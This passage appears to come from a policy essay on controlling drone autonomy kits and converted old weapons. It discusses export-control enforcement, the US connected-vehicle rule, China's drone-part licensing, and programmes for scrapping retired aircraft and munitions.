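The EU's catch-all clause is narrower on military uses. It covers unlisted items if they are for weapons in a country under an arms embargo, and SIPRI counted 22 EU embargoes in 2025. Usually a government tells the exporter that he needs a licence. An exporter who is aware of the military use must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require one. Member states may also extend this duty to exporters who only suspect such a use, so sellers in the single market of 27 countries may face stricter duties in one country than in another.

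### How often officials enforce end-use rules

No published American penalty appears to be for supplying an autonomy kit in breach of the missile and drone rule. BIS's largest standalone penalty was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling to Huawei. Huawei was already on a public blacklist, so officials could prove the breach without proving what Seagate knew about Huawei's plans for the drives.

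BIS also sends officers to foreign buyers to check whether goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork. It made well over a thousand of these checks in 2023. Officers usually choose the sites from licence applications and shipping records, where an unlisted part sold without a licence seldom stands out.

The strongest objection to end-use controls is that small sellers can't afford to check how each buyer will use the kit. Suppose checking a new customer takes a clerk an hour and costs 40 dollars. That comes to 20 cents a kit on an order for 200 Jetson kits, but it probably wipes out the profit on an order for one 249-dollar kit. Sellers therefore check only large orders, and a trader who wants 200 kits can avoid the check by placing many small orders.

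Officials can reduce the burden by naming the buyer themselves. On 25 November 2026 the EU added 15 Russian organisations to its list of military suppliers (Council of the EU, *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026). The same day, it removed an organisation that had stopped the conduct it was listed for and had given "credible assurances" that it wouldn't trade sensitive goods with Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). That is modest evidence that listing can change a company's behaviour, though it works less well on a trader who ships once and closes.

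BIS can write to a company to require a licence for a particular sale, based on its own intelligence and regardless of what the seller knows. In April 2025 the United States used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, though the chip was below the published thresholds. Sending Jetson distributors a letter about named resellers would take far less effort than adding a new list entry, but officials would have to identify the resellers first.

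### Regulating the part that drives the machine

*Regulating Autonomy*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, presents the US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule as a model for drones. The rule, published in January 2025, restricts who may supply two systems in a car: the one that connects it to outside networks and the one that drives it. It bans software for both from companies with ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. It also bans connectivity hardware from those companies, starting with model year 2030. It doesn't ban driving hardware such as cameras.

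Manufacturers and importers have to file a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before the first sale or import each model year. They also have to investigate their suppliers and keep records. Elizabeth Cannon, who ran the Commerce office behind the rule, said industry had probably asked for two years to replace the software and her office thought one was enough. Companies that can't meet a deadline can apply for more time if they explain how they will limit the risk.

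An export rule on the same pattern would control steering software and the computer that runs it as one system, whatever machine they go into. The exporter would declare the system's functions and the machines it fits, and would have to file again if a later update let a tracking module coordinate with other modules. BIS would have a record of every system, including those that didn't require a licence.

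The connected-vehicle rule has power over foreign suppliers because they want to sell in the United States. A Russian drone workshop wants only parts from the American market and will not file a declaration. The car trade also has few manufacturers, and governments register every car. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that many small drones go straight from a foreign website to the buyer, so regulators will probably put the burden on manufacturers, importers and distributors. An export version of the rule would depend on the same firms and their distributors abroad.

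The United States chose a simpler restriction for drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which has to approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the country, stopped approving new foreign-made drones and critical drone components. Within weeks it exempted, until 1 January 2027, drones that the Pentagon had cleared and products that met a domestic-content standard. Drones that already had approval stayed legal, so this rule, too, did not affect existing stock.

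Licensing officials can also restrict a product's functions sale by sale. The Stimson Center describes licence conditions that require makers to prevent a customer from arming or altering a drone. In 2010 General Atomics designed the Predator XP so that it couldn't carry weapons, which made it easier to export. The working group recommended that such protections rely less on hardware and more on software. A kit's software could similarly refuse to run on any airframe except the one named in the licence. A buyer with good engineers could eventually replace the software, but the purchase would then have given him only hardware that he could have bought without a licence.

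Gormley and Speier suggested selling a service instead of a drone. An Israeli company already operated a surveillance drone for the Israeli Air Force, launching and recovering it and handing over control above the target area. An Australian company leased weather drones in sets of three for about 700,000 dollars. Gormley and Speier argued that a customer's insistence on owning the hardware would be a strong sign of bad intentions. They also conceded that useful know-how would almost certainly leak and that contractors might become combatants. A cargo helicopter with a conversion kit could be leased this way, but not a module that explodes with its drone.

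### China's controls on drone parts

China has run the one large trial of controlling ordinary parts at the source. On 1 September 2023 it began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, thermal cameras, lasers, radars and radio equipment, and for some complete drones. It also banned the export of any civil drone for military purposes. It revised the thresholds a year later and again in 2026.

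China could restrict sales of drone parts because its factories dominate the trade. DJI, based in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's consumer drones, and nearby companies supply motors, speed controllers, cameras and batteries to other drone makers. If a Wassenaar member stopped selling cheap motors, it would lose the business to China, but buyers have few other suppliers when China stops selling them.

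The controls caused shortages for individual firms. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, over its sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone while it looked for a new supplier.

Prices are harder to judge, because nobody publishes a reliable series for drone parts. The basic Ukrainian FPV drone still cost around 450 dollars in September 2025, two years after the controls began, and Ukraine had multiplied its output in the meantime. Thermal cameras, which China did control, stayed scarce and expensive, though they were expensive before the controls. The clearest price effect came from a related control in April 2025, when China began licensing exports of several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The European price of dysprosium, which makers add to some motor magnets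 so that they keep working when hot, roughly tripled within weeks.

A shortage of one part has a limited effect once a substitute exists. Suppose the four motors on a 450-dollar drone cost 60 dollars in total from China and 120 dollars from anyone else. A complete ban on the Chinese motors would then raise the price of the drone by 13%, and a crew would need to hit only 13% more often to keep the cost per hit the same. The ban would do much more damage in the months before anyone else could make enough motors. In March 2025 the Ukrainian maker Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones built from Ukrainian-made components, though the component makers still relied on imported materials.

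China also decides whom its controls hurt, as Ukraine and the United States have found. Other governments can't rely on such controls to limit the spread of kits, because Beijing can turn them on and off for its own reasons, and buyers who see that happen start building their own factories. But China licenses a large trade in civil drones without having destroyed it, which suggests that licensing ordinary parts is at least possible, though Western officials often doubt it.

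### Conditions on weapons already sold

The remaining option is to control the old platforms. Sellers can do this most easily at the time of sale. Buyers of US arms and of MTCR items already accept limits on resale or modification. A seller of crewed fighters could also ask buyers to promise not to convert them to fly without a pilot.

Such a promise would be hard to check. American officials visit foreign bases to count certain weapons by serial number, but a converted fighter keeps its serial number, so inspectors would also have to look in the cockpit. In Ukraine, even the counting has fallen behind. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that officials were late with inventories for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in weapons there that needed the closest monitoring. Russia and China could ask for similar promises about Soviet and Chinese aircraft, which make up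 most of the old fleets, but neither has much reason to.

### Scrapping retired aircraft and munitions

A government can destroy its old aircraft so that nobody can convert them. The United States shredded many of its retired F-14 fighters after 2006 to keep spare parts from reaching Iran, which still flew F-14s. Since 2003, it has also paid to destroy more than 40,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles in other countries. Germany asks foreign buyers of its small arms to destroy the weapons that the new ones replace.

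The largest precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, under which governments destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. Gormley and Speier point out that its definition of a combat aircraft doesn't mention a pilot, so a limit written that way could cover an old fighter both before and after it is converted to fly without one. The drafters considered drones as a means of disposal, allowing a government to shoot down up to 200 of its surplus aircraft as target drones and count them as destroyed. Russia left the treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it.

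Buying up old fighters could be cheap compared with defending against them. If a fund paid a hypothetical 200,000 dollars for each of 100 stored MiG-21s, it would spend 20 million dollars. Firing two Tien Kung-3 interceptors at each aircraft, at 620,000 dollars per interceptor, would cost a neighbour 124 million dollars. The purchase would cost less than the interceptors it saved if at least one in six of the aircraft would otherwise have been used in an attack.

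The owners most willing to sell old aircraft to a scrapping fund are those who never planned to convert them, and North Korea wouldn't take the money. The fund would mainly prevent resale, by removing aircraft that a poor government might otherwise sell to someone who wants them as drones. That is a smaller benefit than stopping owners from converting their own aircraft, though the same reasoning justified destroying shoulder-fired missiles.

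Ukraine's history is the strongest argument against giving up old weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine scrapped most of its strategic bombers with American money. In 1999 it gave Russia 11 others, along with about 575 cruise missiles, to settle gas debts. Ukrainian officials say Russia has since fired some of those missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine has also converted old stock of its own. In December 2022 it apparently used modified Tu-141s, Soviet reconnaissance drones from the 1970s, to strike bomber bases deep inside Russia.

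A government with a dangerous neighbour will see that its old aircraft still have military value and keep them. Germany's approach to small arms suggests that a better offer than cash would be to give such a government something more useful for its defence in exchange. Air-defence missiles would suit a country that fears its neighbour's drones, but the countries that could supply them are already short of them.

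Old bombs are even harder to control. Armies keep unguided bombs because they expect to use them, and guidance kits make these bombs, which are cheap to store, more valuable. Russia is the clearest case, since its glide-bomb campaign depends on Soviet stocks that it would not have agreed to destroy before the war and certainly won't now. Disposal programmes destroy old munitions in many countries, mostly because ageing explosives can blow up in storage, and donors could give priority to bombs that fit the common kits. Inspectors can count bombs at a depot and watch the disposal, so destroying bombs is easier to verify than a promise not to install a computer.
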